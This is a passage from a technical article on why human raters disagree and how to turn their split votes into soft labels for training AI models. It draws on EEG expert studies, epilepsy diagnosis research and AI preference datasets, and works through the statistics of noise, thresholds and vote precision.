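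The companies that supplied the raters may also have influenced the labels. Raters from one company tended to choose "better", while those from another, who handled the multilingual items, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, but the multilingual prompts may have been easier. If a developer turns "slightly better" into a 60/40 soft label and "better" into 80/20, it could mistake a difference in rater training for a difference in the answers.

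Agreement is much lower without filtering. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of about 63 percent for Anthropic's early comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. If the two answers are equally popular, that gives a kappa of about 0.26, below the figures for EEG experts and HealthBench physicians. The comparison is rough because each group judged different things.

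### Whether more crowd votes approach expert opinion

In Kong and colleagues' study, a large enough crowd picked nearly the same winners as experts, but this does not happen on every task. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, analysed ratings of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including coherence and relevance.

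The crowdworkers agreed fairly well with one another, but they were measuring something different from what the experts were measuring. One crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, while the crowd's average had a correlation of at most 0.07 with the experts' average. Given how consistent the crowd's scores were, even an unlimited number of similar crowdworkers would raise the correlation with the experts only to about 0.08.

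The cause is unclear. Both groups had the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first-round scores before the second. Kong and colleagues' crowd received constant feedback based on expert votes, which may explain why it approached expert opinion, although the tasks also differed. Before paying for more crowd votes, a developer can have both groups rate a small shared sample and check whether their averages converge.

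Each item needs more than a few votes, as the MultiPref collection shows. It has 10,461 pairs of AI answers, each with votes from two crowdworkers and two experts, who have graduate degrees in the relevant field (*ResponseRank*, 2025). Raters favoured different answers in about 39 percent of the pairs (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024).

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1 percent of MultiPref items. On 2,885 items, the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups still gave different labels on 23.6 percent of these items and chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent. Jha concludes that the choice of group matters for individual items.

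But chance could produce similar numbers even if the groups had identical views. Suppose that on every item, 65 percent of each group favour one answer, 20 percent call it a tie and 15 percent favour the other. Two experts would then disagree just over half the time. On items where each group's two raters agreed, the groups would give different labels 23 percent of the time and choose opposite winners 8 percent of the time. Real items vary in difficulty, which would lower these figures, so the groups may still differ, but two votes per item from each group are too few to tell.

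### How EEG readers differ from raters of AI outputs

Ghafouri and colleagues list three conditions under which ratings reflect real preferences: raters share an understanding of what they are judging, they have stable views about it, and the rating format captures those views. EEG specialists come closest to meeting the first condition because they have published definitions for each class. Raters of AI outputs may have to judge whether an answer is "helpful", which one person could take to mean informative, another comforting and another practical. These raters could disagree with each other even if each one is consistent.

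The table gives a broad comparison. Individual projects differ, especially in how they train general raters.

| | EEG specialists | Clinicians judging AI outputs | General raters judging AI outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared training | A year or more of specialist training in reading EEGs | Medical training, but not necessarily in grading AI answers | From none to a relevant degree and a qualification test |
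| Common terminology | Published definitions used across hospitals | Criteria written for each project | Guidelines written for each project |
| Feedback from outcomes | Sometimes, from the patient's diagnosis or later course | Usually none, though some studies supply a reference answer | Usually none, apart from checks against other raters |
| Stakes | High in clinical work, low in a labelling study | Low, because no patient's care depends on the grade | Mainly pay and continued access to work |

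EEG scoring has less of an advantage in feedback than in training and terminology. Kong and colleagues point out that nobody has yet established an outside standard for the six classes, such as a patient's later risk of seizures. The contest's feedback therefore taught participants to match expert opinion, which may be wrong.

A specialist who reads a patient's EEG may worry about missing a seizure, but labelling a research segment need not affect anyone's treatment, so the stakes for specialists and general raters differ less than they seem to. If a project excludes general raters who often disagree with others, however, they may guess the popular answer instead of giving an honest one. The votes would then agree more closely without the items being any clearer. A developer who wants soft labels should therefore screen raters on items with clear answers and not penalise them for disagreeing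 on ambiguous ones.

### How precise a vote share is

Even with ideal raters, a few votes give only a rough estimate of how a larger group would split. If a fraction *p* of all suitable raters would choose an answer, and *n* of them vote independently, the standard error of the vote share is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error is the typical distance between the observed share and the true one. For an evenly split item, it is 0.29 with 3 votes and 0.16 with 10. It varies inversely with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. The table also shows results for an item on which 70 percent of raters would choose A and 30 percent B.

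| Votes | Standard error of a 50 percent share | Chance that a 70/30 item looks unanimous | Chance that B wins or ties on a 70/30 item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 58% | 51% |
| 3 | 0.29 | 37% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 3% | 15% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.05 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

With three votes per item, more than a third of the items on which raters would split 70/30 look unanimous, and more than a fifth get the wrong hard label. Ten votes, the minimum for Kong and colleagues' consensus labels, reveal most splits but still leave a wide margin of error. Even with 100 votes, the 95 percent margin of error on an even split is about 10 percentage points in either direction.

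Small samples also make raters look more certain than they are. The true entropy of a 70/30 item is 0.88 bits. Three votes produce either a unanimous result, with an entropy of 0, or a two-to-one split, with an entropy of 0.92. The measured entropy averages 0.58 bits, about a third too low. A developer who compares the entropy of two collections should therefore use the same number of votes per item in both.

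In the HealthBench data, 94.1 percent of cases have exactly two grades. Two physicians would disagree 50 percent of the time on an evenly split case and 42 percent of the time on a 70/30 case, so a single disagreement is almost no help in telling the two kinds of case apart. The overall disagreement rate of 22.5 percent is still precise because it averages over thousands of cases.

Averages over a panel can also hide how unreliable its members are. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) gives reliabilities of 0.75 to 0.94, on a scale up to 1, for five experts who scored answers by AI models and doctors. These figures are for the average of all five scores. The Spearman–Brown formula converts a panel's reliability *R* into that of one member:

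*R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*)

Here *k* is the number of raters. A panel figure of 0.75 corresponds to about 0.37 for one expert, and 0.94 to about 0.76. A developer who plans to use one expert per item should expect the single-expert figures.

These calculations assume raters vote independently and come from the right group. More votes reduce sampling error, but they can't correct a habit the whole group shares, such as the contest crowd's apparent reluctance to choose "other".

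### Why one vote per item can be enough for training

A developer can train a model without a precise vote share for every item. If the developer picks one rater at random for each item and trains on that person's answer, the model receives the same correction on average as it would from the full soft label.

The cross-entropy loss on a single rater's vote is −log *q*, where *q* is the model's probability for the class the rater chose. If the rater is picked at random, the chance of a vote for each class equals that class's share in the soft label, so the average loss equals the cross-entropy with the soft label.

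The same holds for the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the model. In a standard classifier, the gradient for each class's score is the model's probability minus the label's. Suppose the true split is 70/30 and the model gives A a probability of 0.6. A vote for A produces a gradient of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and a vote for B produces 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. The average is

0.7 × (−0.4) + 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.1

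The full soft label gives the same result, 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. In both cases, training raises the model's probability for A until it reaches 0.7.

For a fixed number of votes, spreading them thinly also makes the average gradient less noisy. Let *V* be the total number of votes and *m* the number per item. The variance of the average gradient is

(*mB* + *W*) / *V*

where *B* measures how much the gradient differs between items and *W* how much it varies between votes on the same item. The variance is lowest when *m* is 1. With 10,000 votes, a developer would therefore usually do better to label 10,000 items once than 1,000 items ten times, provided that new items cost little. AI developers can generate new answers cheaply, and hospitals that monitor patients continuously record far more EEG than experts can label.

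Developers often do something close to this already. *ResponseRank* describes training on one randomly chosen vote out of the four that MultiPref has for each item, to imitate typical data collection for human feedback.

The argument holds only if the single vote is random, so a majority label can't take its place. A majority of three raters would pick A on a 70/30 item 78 percent of the time, and a majority of many raters would almost always pick it. Developers also need to assign raters to items at random. If strict raters judge all the medical answers, the model will learn their strictness as if it were a property of those answers.

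The equivalence also holds only on average. A model that sees the same item many times during training may memorise its one vote and become far too confident. To learn a 70/30 split from single votes, it has to combine evidence from similar items, which is harder for rare kinds of item.

Researchers also need several votes on the same item to find out why raters disagree or to test a model against the spread of their answers. Jha could not compare groups of raters in PRISM, another collection of human feedback, because only one person had rated each conversation.

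A developer can meet both needs by collecting one vote on most items and many votes on a random subset. Philipp and colleagues used a similar design. All ten physicians rated a random core of 200 questions, and two physicians rated each of the other 3,600. The tenth physician rated one of these only when the first two disagreed about an answer. That rule saves effort for hard labels but is less suitable for soft labels. Two physicians would agree 58 percent of the time on an answer that splits physicians 70/30, and the answer would then usually still look unanimous, even though it is not.

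## Finding out why raters disagree

A vote share doesn't show why raters disagree, so a developer needs other evidence to decide whether to keep the disagreement in the soft label, correct for it or collect better votes. EEG researchers have mostly favoured the explanation that experts see the same thing in a recording but differ in how readily they say yes. Their data support this explanation, but less strongly than they conclude.

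### The threshold model

The threshold model splits a yes-or-no judgement into two steps. The reader first places the item on a scale of evidence, say from 0 (certainly not a discharge) to 100 (certainly a discharge), and then says yes if the evidence exceeds a personal threshold. In the pure form of the model, all readers place an item at the same point, so they disagree only when their thresholds differ.

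Suppose eight experts have thresholds of 20, 30, 40, 45, 55, 60, 70 and 80, and all of them place a wave at 50. The four with thresholds below 50 say yes and the other four say no. The soft label is (0.5, 0.5), even though the experts agree completely about the evidence and would all have written 50 if they had reported that instead.

A different group could produce the same vote. Suppose all eight experts have a threshold of 50, but four place the wave at 30 and four place it at 70. These experts disagree about the wave itself. Nobody could tell from this vote alone which group cast it, but votes on other waves would help. In the first group, anyone who accepts a weak wave also accepts every stronger one. A wave at 35 gets yes votes from the two most lenient experts, and a wave at 65 gets them from the six most lenient. In the second group, the experts who say yes to one wave may say no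 to the next.

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, has terms for these differences. Level noise arises because some raters say yes more readily than others across all items. Pattern noise arises because raters react differently, but stably, to particular kinds of item. Occasion noise is a change in the same rater's answer to an item from one time to another. Under the threshold model, most disagreement is level noise.

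### Measuring a rater's threshold

Researchers can't observe a threshold directly, so they compare each rater with the group. *Development of Expert-level Classification of Seizures and Other Highly Epileptiform Brain Activity* gives the method for the six EEG classes. The researchers took segments with at least ten votes and sorted them into five bins by the share of experts who had chosen a given class. For each bin, they calculated how often one particular expert had chosen it. They then fitted a calibration curve to the five points:

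logit(*y*) = logit(*x*) + θ

Here *x* is the share of the group that says yes, *y* is how often this expert says yes, and logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). An expert with θ = 0 says yes as often as the group does. A positive θ means the expert is an over-caller, who says yes more readily than the group, and a negative θ means the expert is an under-caller.

Raising θ by 1 multiplies the odds of a yes by about 2.7. If 30 percent of the group says yes, the odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. For an expert with θ = 1, the odds become 1.16, which is a 54 percent chance of a yes.

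| Share of the group that says yes | Expert with θ = −1 | Expert with θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 23% |
| 30% | 14% | 54% |
| 50% | 27% | 73% |
| 70% | 46% | 86% |
| 90% | 77% | 96% |

Because the curve has only one parameter, it can't describe an expert who over-calls one kind of item and under-calls another. That expert might get a θ of 0. The curve also compares each expert with the group, not the truth, so it wouldn't show over-calling that everyone shares.

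Yuan and colleagues placed their nine experts on a scale from −100 to 100 that comes from the same curve, where θ = 1 is about 32. In the first round, the most lenient expert scored 61 and the strictest −61. If half of the earlier experts had accepted a wave, the lenient expert would accept it 89 percent of the time and the strict one 11 percent, according to their fitted curves.

In the second round, at least 30 days later, the experts kept the same order from strictest to most lenient, except that two in the middle swapped places. A threshold therefore seems to be a personal habit that a developer could estimate from one batch of ratings and expect to see again in the next.

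### Eight experts and one shared model

The best-known evidence for the threshold model comes from a study by Jing and colleagues, in which eight specialists judged 13,262 candidate waves. To select these waves, nine experts first marked 87,636 candidates in 991 recordings. Software then grouped waves of similar shape and kept one from each of 12,602 groups, and the researchers added 660 waves from recordings with no reported discharges. On average, two specialists gave the same answer on 72.4 percent of the waves, with a kappa of 0.49.

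To find out why the experts disagreed, Jing and colleagues measured 23 features of each wave, such as its height, duration and steepness. They used these features to fit one statistical model to all eight experts' votes. The model gives each wave a probability of being a discharge. For each expert, the researchers then chose the probability cutoff that best reproduced that expert's votes. The cutoffs ranged from 0.24 to 0.82. With these cutoffs, the model matched a median of 80 percent of an expert's votes, with a range of 73 to 88 percent.

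The researchers also fitted a separate model to each expert, so that the weight of each feature could vary between experts. The separate models were no more accurate than the shared one, to two decimal places. Jing and colleagues concluded that experts behave as if they share one model of what a discharge looks like, and that different thresholds largely explain their disagreements.

The comparison can't rule out personal habits that don't involve the 23 features, because the separate models had no way to detect them. The experts saw ten seconds of EEG on all channels, while the features mostly describe the shape of one wave. If one expert distrusted sharp waves in a sleeping patient, for example, neither kind of model could detect that. Some of the 80 percent also takes little skill to reach, because a program that always answers no would match most of a very strict expert's votes.

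Jing and colleagues find further support for the threshold model in the experts' higher agreement on whole recordings. Two experts agreed 80.9 percent of the time on whether a recording contained any discharge. The model predicts this, since a strict expert and a lenient one will both accept the clearest wave in a recording even if they disagree about the weaker ones. The experts' counts of discharges per recording also had an average correlation of 0.96. But some recordings had far more candidate waves than others, so the counts would have been correlated even if the experts had chosen different waves.

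All but two of the participating experts had trained at the same institution. A shared scale of evidence may come partly from shared teaching, which most raters of AI outputs don't have.

### Testing the threshold model on the votes

The pure threshold model can be tested without a statistical model. Under this model, if any three experts are ranked by strictness, the most lenient must say yes whenever the middle one does, and the strictest must say no whenever the middle one does. The middle expert should therefore never disagree with both of the others.

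Jing and colleagues give the percent agreement for every pair of experts, which is enough to calculate how often each of three experts stood alone. When two experts disagree, the third must side with one of them, so one of the two stands alone. If *d* is the percentage of waves on which a pair disagreed, then expert *i* stood alone against *j* and *k* on

(*d*ᵢⱼ + *d*ᵢₖ − *d*ⱼₖ) / 2

percent of the waves. Three of the experts with similar voting records disagreed with each other on 15.0, 13.8 and 15.2 percent. By this formula, they stood alone on 8.2, 6.8 and 7.0 percent. Whichever of them has the middle threshold, that expert should have stood alone on none, so thresholds explain little of the disagreement among these three.

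The result is different for three experts with very different voting records. The three pairs disagreed on 24.3, 44.5 and 62.4 percent of the waves, but the middle expert disagreed with both of the others on only 3.2 percent. Differences in threshold account for nearly all of their disagreement.

If every expert had used the same threshold, about half of the disagreement would probably have remained. This rough overall estimate comes from the pairs of experts whose answers were most alike, since their thresholds are probably close. These pairs still disagreed on 13 to 16 percent of the waves, compared with an average of 27.6 percent across all pairs.

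The calibration curves also indicate that something besides thresholds affected which waves some experts accepted. Four of the eight experts had curves close to the diagonal, so they were about as likely as the group to say yes at every level of support. If experts differed only in their thresholds, each curve would be a step. For example, the expert with the fourth-lowest threshold would reject every wave with three or fewer yes votes and accept every wave with four or more.

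### Thirty experts and six classes

The 52 percent agreement on the six classes comes from a larger study in which Jing and colleagues had 30 experts from 18 institutions sort 50,697 segments. For each class, the researchers compared each expert's true positive rate, or sensitivity, with their false positive rate. The first is how often the expert recognised segments that belonged to the class according to the group, and the second is how often the expert put other segments into it.

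If experts have equal skill and differ only in their thresholds, a lenient expert will have more true positives and more false positives than a strict one, and all the experts will lie on a single curve. One curve explained a median of 95 percent of the variation. Jing and colleagues concluded that most of the variation between experts comes from differences in their thresholds rather than expertise.

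The fit was worse for sensitivity against precision, the share of an expert's yes answers that are correct. One curve explained a median of 75 percent of the variation, and as little as 59 percent. Precision shows differences in false positives more clearly when a class is uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 segments are seizures and two experts each find 70 of them. One wrongly calls 3 percent of the other segments seizures, and the other 6 percent. These rates look similar, but they produce 27 and 54 false alarms, so the experts' precision is 72 and 56 percent. The worse fit therefore suggests differences in skill that are hard to see in the 95 percent figure.

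Both percentages are based on each expert's totals, so they don't show how much of the disagreement on individual segments comes from thresholds. Suppose two experts each find 70 out of 100 seizures and have the same number of false alarms. They occupy the same point on the curve, so a single curve fits them both perfectly, regardless of which seizures each one found. If only thresholds mattered, they would have found the same 70 seizures, but if they missed seizures independently of each other, they would disagree on 42 of the 100.

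The larger study does strengthen the case for a shared scale in one respect. Its experts came from many institutions, so one hospital's training can't explain why their overall performance was similar.

### Judging the same cases twice

No expert judged the same item twice in either study by Jing and colleagues, so neither study could separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Nascimento, McLaren and colleagues (2026) collected repeat judgements in *Noise in the diagnosis of epilepsy by experts*, on the broader question of whether a patient has epilepsy. Twenty specialists read 50 written cases, then read the same cases again at least 30 days later.

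Each case began with the patient's history and examination. The specialist rated the likelihood of epilepsy as low, intermediate or high. Anyone who chose "intermediate" then saw a short EEG sample and, if available, a summary of the brain scan, and had to answer yes or no. The researchers divided the variation in the answers into four parts.

| Source of variation | After the history alone | Final diagnosis |
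|---|---|---|
| Real differences between cases | 66% | 69% |
| Level noise | 23% | 5% |
| Pattern noise | 10% | 24% |
| Occasion noise | 1% | 1% |

When the specialists had seen only the patient's history, they differed mainly in how willing they were to diagnose epilepsy without tests. They did so in anywhere from 0 to 17 of the 50 cases. In the final diagnosis, level noise shrank and pattern noise replaced it. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this to specialists giving different weight to the same information. For instance, one might give more weight to a loss of bladder control during an attack, and another to a sharp wave on the EEG.

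However, the answer options changed at the same time as the information. In the first step, a cautious specialist could choose "intermediate" for every patient. The second step removed that option, which may have reduced some of the level noise. We therefore can't tell from this design how much of the shift came from the test results and how much from having to choose.

The final diagnoses are evidence against the threshold model, because level noise makes up only about a sixth of all the noise in them, compared with about two-thirds after the history alone. Thresholds probably matter most when raters judge one kind of evidence, such as the shape of a wave, and less when they have to combine several kinds. Comparing two AI answers on accuracy, tone and length seems more like making a diagnosis than judging a wave, so pattern noise may well be larger there too, although this is an inference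 from a different task.

### Whether occasion noise is really so small

The specialists reversed 162 of 1,000 final diagnoses, or 16 percent, between the two sittings, even though occasion noise was only 1 percent. Nascimento and colleagues explain that most reversals occur in cases where the specialist is almost undecided, so a tiny shift is enough to change the answer.

A simple model can test whether this is enough. Suppose each judgement is the sum of several normally distributed parts, and the specialist says yes when the sum passes a cutoff that about half of all judgements pass. If two judgements have a fraction ρ of their variation in common, they disagree with probability

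arccos(ρ) / π

When two specialists judge the same case, their judgments share only the effect of the case itself, and differences between cases account for 69 percent of the variation. The formula then gives a disagreement rate of 26 percent, which is what the study found. When one specialist judges a case twice, the two judgments share everything except occasion noise. If occasion noise is 1 percent of the variation, ρ is 0.99 and the formula gives a reversal rate of 4.5 percent. For a reversal rate of 16 percent, occasion noise would have to be about 12 percent of the variation.

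The explanation is therefore right in principle but accounts for less than a third of the reversals. Real cases may not follow a normal distribution, and the published figure may be based on a narrower definition of occasion noise. But the same model matches the disagreement between specialists without any adjustment, so the 1 percent figure is probably much too low.

The raw rates lead to a similar view. Two specialists disagreed on 26 percent of cases, and one specialist disagreed with their own answer from a month earlier on 16 percent. Asking a colleague instead of the same specialist thus added only 10 percentage points of disagreement.

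Other studies also find that experts change their answers on a second reading often enough to matter. In *Intra-rater reliability in EEG interpretation by experts*, 13 experts gave the same answer 90 percent of the time when judging again whether an EEG showed an epileptiform abnormality, and 82 percent of the time for other abnormalities. For focal epileptiform abnormalities, the more confident experts were less consistent, so a rater's confidence can't safely replace asking again. Among Yuan and colleagues' nine experts, the kappa between each expert's two rounds ranged from 0.48 to 0.85, although the rounds also differed in whether the experts used written criteria.

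### Agreement on the wrong answer

Level, pattern and occasion noise describe how raters differ from one another or from themselves, so measuring them cannot reveal an error that nearly everyone makes. Nascimento and colleagues could look for such errors because doctors had later settled each patient's diagnosis, either by recording an attack on video and EEG or by following the patient for at least six months.

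Most of the specialists contradicted the established diagnosis in 11 of the 50 cases. In three of those cases, 85 to 90 percent of the answers were wrong. All three patients had epilepsy, and most of the specialists said they did not.

The votes did not show when the majority was wrong. In one of the three cases, the patient had epilepsy, but 34 of the 40 answers from the two sittings were "no epilepsy", and four of the 20 specialists changed their minds. Another case had the same figures, but that patient did not have epilepsy. Both patients would get a soft label of 0.15 for epilepsy.

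The specialists may still have reasoned well. They had only a short summary of a first visit, while the established diagnosis drew on information that came later. If 15 percent is a fair estimate from the summary, some patients with that estimate should turn out to have epilepsy. Nascimento and colleagues had also included many difficult cases on purpose. But we need outside evidence to tell whether the vote share is a fair estimate or a shared mistake.

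Specialists who changed their answers less often tended to agree more with the group's majority (a correlation of 0.46), but they were no more accurate against the established diagnosis (−0.09). With only 20 specialists, the study could have missed a modest relationship between consistency and accuracy. Still, a developer who keeps the most consistent raters should expect labels that are more uniform but not necessarily more correct.

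### Causes of disagreement about AI outputs

All three kinds of noise can occur when people rate AI outputs, but some of it may reflect the raters' preferences or values. A rater who consistently prefers short answers produces pattern noise, as does a specialist who reacts unusually strongly to one detail of a patient's history. The specialist is probably making an error, but a developer may want to learn the rater's preference. A rater's threshold can also express a value, since someone who calls an answer harmful on slight evidence may sincerely want AI systems to be more cautious.

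*Diverging Preferences* (2024), an early attempt to sort the causes, examined comparisons on which raters had disagreed. It grouped the causes into four categories: underspecified prompts, differences in answer style, refusals, and rating errors. Most of the disagreements did not fit the usual assumption that a split vote is just noise around one correct preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether individual raters scored consistently. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had scored in PRISM, a dataset in which people rate AI answers on a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of the pairs, or 20 percent.

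They then examined 44 of these inconsistencies in which the prompt, answer and AI model were exactly the same, and assigned each one a cause:

| Cause | Share of the 44 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No preference to report | 57% | One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
| A preference formed on the spot | 32% | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
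| A failure in the rating itself | 9% | An answer that merely repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled view | 2% | An answer about insurrection leaders got 63 and 85 |

These percentages cover only answers that changed. The researchers couldn't ask the raters why, so they inferred the causes from the content. A rater with a firm value would give the same score both times, so that answer would never enter the sample. The single unsettled view therefore doesn't show how often people disagree over values.

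Carelessness could also explain the "Hello" scores. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear items. That makes general carelessness less likely, though a careful rater may still pay little attention to a greeting. A developer may not need to know whether the rater was bored or had no opinion, because the score isn't worth training on in either case.

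The wording of a prompt can also change a rater's score. In PluriHarms, a collection of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores the same person gave to prompts with the same meaning but different wording. On a scale from 0 to 100, 17 percent of these pairs of scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to one wording of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another. This evidence comes from only three pairs of prompts, and a rater who didn't understand the technical terms in one version could have produced the same gap.

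The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also gave harm scores that were about 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency leans towards permissiveness, but the limits of the scale could also explain it. If most of the prompts are harmful, random scores will pull a rater's average down towards the middle of the scale. And someone who scores nearly every prompt above 90 can't be inconsistent by 15 points. Occasion noise can therefore look like level noise. Inconsistency had little connection with the raters' demographics, politics or psychological traits, so a developer can't avoid it by recruiting a particular kind of person.

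Unclear prompts also cause disagreement, as the HealthBench grades showed. Those grades depended little on which physician gave them, which suggests that level noise was small. Since the physicians didn't grade the same answers twice, the rest of their disagreement could be pattern noise, occasion noise or both.

The table lists what a developer could expect to see for each cause. It combines the EEG findings with the reasoning above, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole on AI feedback.

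| Cause | When the same rater sees the item again | What else gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Different thresholds | Usually the same answer | Lenient raters accept everything that strict raters accept, and more |
| Carelessness | The answer often changes | The rater also makes mistakes on items with clear answers |
| No stable preference | The answer often changes | The rater does well on clear items |
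| Unclear prompt | The answer may change | Adding the missing context reduces the disagreement |
| Taste or values | The same answer | Some raters side with each other on the same kinds of item |
| Different readings of the criterion | The same answer | Raters give different reasons |

### A procedure for a new set of ratings

A developer can work through these causes in order, starting with occasion noise, which can be measured by repeating items. Until the developer knows how often answers change at random, they can't reliably infer a rater's threshold or values from them. With Nascimento and colleagues' design, in which 20 raters each judge 50 items twice, the developer could estimate the overall reversal rate to within about 3 percentage points and a single rater's rate to within about 10. The repeats should include both clear and ambiguous items, and raters shouldn't know that they will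 see them again.

The developer then compares the reversal rate with how often different raters disagree on the same items. If two raters disagree no more often than one rater reverses a rating, there are no stable differences to look for. If they disagree much more often, the remaining steps are worthwhile. Text is probably easier to remember than an EEG trace, so 30 days between ratings may still be too short for memorable answers. If raters remember their earlier ratings, occasion noise will look too small.

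The developer can next estimate each rater's threshold, θ, for yes-or-no questions such as "Is this harmful?", using a set of items with at least ten votes each. The group's share of yes votes should leave out the rater's own vote, which would otherwise pull the curve towards the diagonal. The developer can then test whether thresholds explain the disagreement well by taking raters in threes and counting how often the one with the middle threshold disagrees with both others.

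This step has to change when raters compare two answers, because a general readiness to say yes has no direct counterpart in a choice between A and B. The nearest equivalents are the habits of picking whichever answer comes first and of calling close pairs a tie. Researchers can detect the first by randomizing the order of the answers and the second by checking each rater's share of ties.

Thresholds can't produce camps, which are groups of raters who side with each other and against the rest. Suppose four raters accept blunt refusals and reject apologetic ones, while four others do the opposite. If half the items are blunt refusals and half are apologetic ones, all eight raters accept half the items and have a θ of 0. Every item splits the raters 4 to 4, and every rater gives the same answers a month later. Neither of the first two steps would reveal why they disagree.

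To find such camps, the developer can use each rater's θ to predict their probability of saying yes to each item, then subtract that prediction from their actual vote. If thresholds and chance explain all the disagreement, these differences should be uncorrelated between raters. In the example, they would be identical within each camp and opposite between camps. The check requires raters who have judged many of the same items. With 100 shared items, chance alone typically produces correlations of about ±0.1, so only clearly larger ones are worth investigating.

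The last step is to ask raters for their reasons, because some causes of disagreement can't be detected from the votes. Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency checks can't detect raters who interpret a word such as "helpful" differently but apply their own interpretation consistently. Such raters would look like groups with different values even if they want the same things from an AI system.

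*Sensitivity and specificity of the Salzburg EEG criteria for nonconvulsive status epilepticus* traced each disagreement between two raters to the criterion behind it. The raters looked for prolonged seizures without convulsions in 469 EEG recordings and disagreed on 107. A third of the disagreements concerned the criteria for rhythmic slow waves, and another 29 percent concerned whether a pattern fluctuated. Clearer guidance on these two points could therefore address more than half of the disagreements.

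A developer could do the same with a sample of split items on which each rater gave the same answer when asked again. If the raters describe an AI answer in the same way but reach different verdicts, they differ in their thresholds or values, and rewriting the definitions is unlikely to help. If they describe it differently, the developer should clarify the question and collect new votes before turning any votes into a soft label.

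## Turning votes into a target distribution

Once a developer has some idea why raters disagree, they still have to convert the votes into probabilities. A soft label can estimate how a larger group of raters would answer, or how likely each answer is to be correct. The two can differ widely, and methods vary mainly in which one they estimate and what they assume about the raters. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) advises researchers to decide first how subjective the task is.

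### Vote shares and smoothing

The simplest method sets the probability of each class to its share of the votes, *c* out of *n*, which treats raters as interchangeable. It suits items with many votes when the aim is to predict how similar people would answer. With few votes, a class that nobody chose gets a probability of 0, although the next rater might well choose it.

Smoothing fixes this by adding α imaginary votes to each of the *K* classes:

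(*c* + α) / (*n* + *K*α)

Suppose ten EEG experts give the six classes 5, 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0 votes.

| Method | Class with 5 votes | Class with 4 votes | Class with 1 vote | Each class with no votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0 |
| One imaginary vote, split across the six classes (α = 1/6) | 0.470 | 0.379 | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| One imaginary vote for each class (α = 1) | 0.375 | 0.313 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
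| Softmax of the vote counts | 0.711 | 0.262 | 0.013 | 0.005 |

Setting α = 1 adds six imaginary votes to ten real ones, which is a lot. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tested several values of α on small samples of votes, using the answers of 100 raters as the reference. Splitting a single imaginary vote across the classes gave the lowest KL divergence at every sample size. Adding a whole vote per class smoothed too much, especially in the smallest samples, but with ten real votes the choice made little difference.

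Smoothing can also bias a model that learns from many items with few votes each. Suppose raters would split 70/30 on each of many similar items, and each item has one random vote. Without smoothing, the average target for the more popular answer is 0.70. Adding one imaginary vote for each of the two answers gives every item a target of 0.67 for the answer its rater chose and 0.33 for the other. The average target for the more popular answer then falls to 0.57, and the model learns 0.57 instead of 0.70. Smoothing is safer when someone will use each label by itself, for example to test a model on a single item.

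The imaginary votes can be unequal. In *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024), a model predicted how people would answer a question about an image, and the researchers updated that prediction with real answers. This generally needed fewer real answers than equal imaginary votes to come close to the full vote shares. It works only if the model's predictions are reasonable, so it may be risky for unusual items.

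The last row of the table uses the softmax function, which *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes as an alternative to the vote share. Softmax raises *e*, about 2.7, to the power of each count and divides each result by the sum of the results. A one-vote lead gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 whether the count is 1 to 0 or 50 to 49, so the result does not estimate how a larger group would split.

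None of these formulas accounts for who voted, which can greatly affect the result. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* reports that when different groups of three reviewers decided by majority, the number of recordings judged to have prolonged seizure activity ranged from 4 to 18 out of 604.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

The developer can give more weight to the votes of more accurate raters. The weighted share of a class is the total weight of the raters who chose it, divided by the total weight of everyone who voted. Kong and colleagues used such weights to pick the winning class in their EEG contest. They treated each of the six classes as a separate yes-or-no question and averaged a participant's accuracy over the six.

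Such weights barely separate good raters from bad ones. A participant who mistakes a seizure for LPD is wrong about those two classes but correctly rules out the other four. Someone who guessed at random would name the right class one time in six and still have an expected weight of about 0.72, compared with 1 for a perfect rater. The weighting therefore contributed little to the crowd's success.

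Probability theory gives a much steeper scale. If raters make independent errors on a yes-or-no question, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability *a* is ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)). That is 0 for a rater who guesses, 0.85 for one who is right 70 percent of the time and 2.20 for one who is right 90 percent of the time.

On a question of taste, however, "accuracy" can only mean agreement with other raters, so weighting votes by accuracy would give less weight to people with minority views, who are already outnumbered.

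### Inferring one true answer

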